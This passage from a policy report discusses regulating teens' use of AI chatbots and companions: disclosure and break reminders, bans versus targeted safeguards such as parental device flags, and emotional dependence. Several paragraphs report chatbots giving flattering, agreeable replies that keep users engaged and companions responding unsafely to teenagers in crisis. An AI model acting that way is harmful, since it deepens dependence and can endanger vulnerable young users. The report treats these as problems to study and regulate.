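Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee doubt that it helps to remind users that a chatbot isn't human. In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo says several studies have found that people who feel connected to chatbots already know this. Figueroa thinks most teens know it too. For the memo's participants, talking to a machine was part of the appeal, because it can't gossip or look down on anyone.

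Campos-Castillo also thinks reminders could do harm. A user who remembers that no person is listening may confide more, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment. Others may feel sad that their companion isn't real. She worries most that a vulnerable user with nobody else might think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot in its own reality.

These are reasons to run experiments, and she doesn't present them as proof that reminders fail. The studies of attached users leave out people who lost interest once they thought about what they were talking to, so they can't show how many attachments reminders prevent. Researchers could randomly assign users to get reminders or not, and vary the wording, though they would have to take great care with anyone at risk.

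The timing of the reminders is another weakness. A notice that appears after three hours reaches only people in very long sessions. They may well be the ones at most risk, but a teenager who asks ChatGPT a quick question every night would never see it. The young woman who asked for help with stress at four in the morning would have had her grounding exercise long before it appeared.

A chatbot's style shows in every message, and the adolescents who compared two invented chats felt less close to the chatbot that was openly artificial. JCOTS similarly recommends a disclosure that stays on the screen and a default version that doesn't imitate empathy. It also recommends break reminders every two hours for all users.

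### Ban companions, target particular harms or prevent dependence?

Supporters of firm limits point to the children who have died. They argue that neither a 14-year-old nor a parent can tell whether an AI companion will respond safely in a crisis, and that the company profits from long conversations. They want companies to be required to show that a product is safe before children can use it. In 2025, James Steyer of Common Sense Media said that AI companions "are not safe for kids under 18" while backing a California bill to restrict them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it might have amounted to a total ban for minors. The evidence supports limits on companions more than limits on all chatbots, because companions did worst in the early test with fictional teenagers.

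Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants targeted safeguards instead. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose accepts that recent suicides show a need for regulation, but argues that bans cut children off from useful tools and that age checks for everyone force companies to collect more personal data. Under Ambrose's main proposal, a parent could flag a phone or computer as a child's when setting it up. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for this flag and block the child from that content. The parent would set the flag once, and wouldn't need to know which chatbots the child uses.

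Ambrose also wants rules for conversations about suicidal thoughts, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, more research, and parental controls that suit different families. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill, would let parents set time limits and turn off notifications. Mullin (2026) criticizes the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

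Supporters of a ban can reply that a flag protects only children whose parents set it, and that years of optional controls did not solve social media's problems. Ambrose answers that social media rules are a poor model for chatbots, and that bans would treat a lonely child's chatbot companion and a useful study aid as the same danger.

Figueroa thinks acute harm and bans get too much attention compared with dependence. A law can stop chatbots from encouraging suicide and still leave a generation relying on a few companies for advice about love, family and friendship. One of her interviewees said that "if the servers shut down, we are just out of luck." She doesn't want to keep teenagers away from chatbots, since some use them to understand a friend's or parent's point of view and keep arguments from getting worse. She wants lawmakers to require chatbots to discourage dependence, give social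 advice less confidently, and encourage users to talk to people.

Figueroa and Ambrose disagree most about design. Ambrose warns policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or perpetuate the "addiction" narrative, while Figueroa blames agreeable, flattering chatbots for keeping people engaged. The evidence partly supports both. Researchers haven't shown that ordinary use makes many teenagers dependent, so Ambrose's caution about addiction is reasonable. But in experiments with adults, approving replies made people less willing to repair a relationship, which is a reason to reduce sycophancy even if nobody becomes dependent.

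Lawmakers have moved toward Figueroa's position since she wrote in June. Later that month, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, and Curtis named "unhealthy emotional dependence" as one of its targets, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). New York's ban covers features that build emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

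Dependence is hard to define in law, because a regulator can't easily distinguish a dependent teenager from one who likes ChatGPT. Regulators could more easily test how often a chatbot suggests talking to another person when a simulated teenager describes a problem, and whether the suggestion is useful. The boy who used to ask his mother everything might only need a reminder to ask her again, but the young adult in the memo who was estranged from their family would need the name of someone else.
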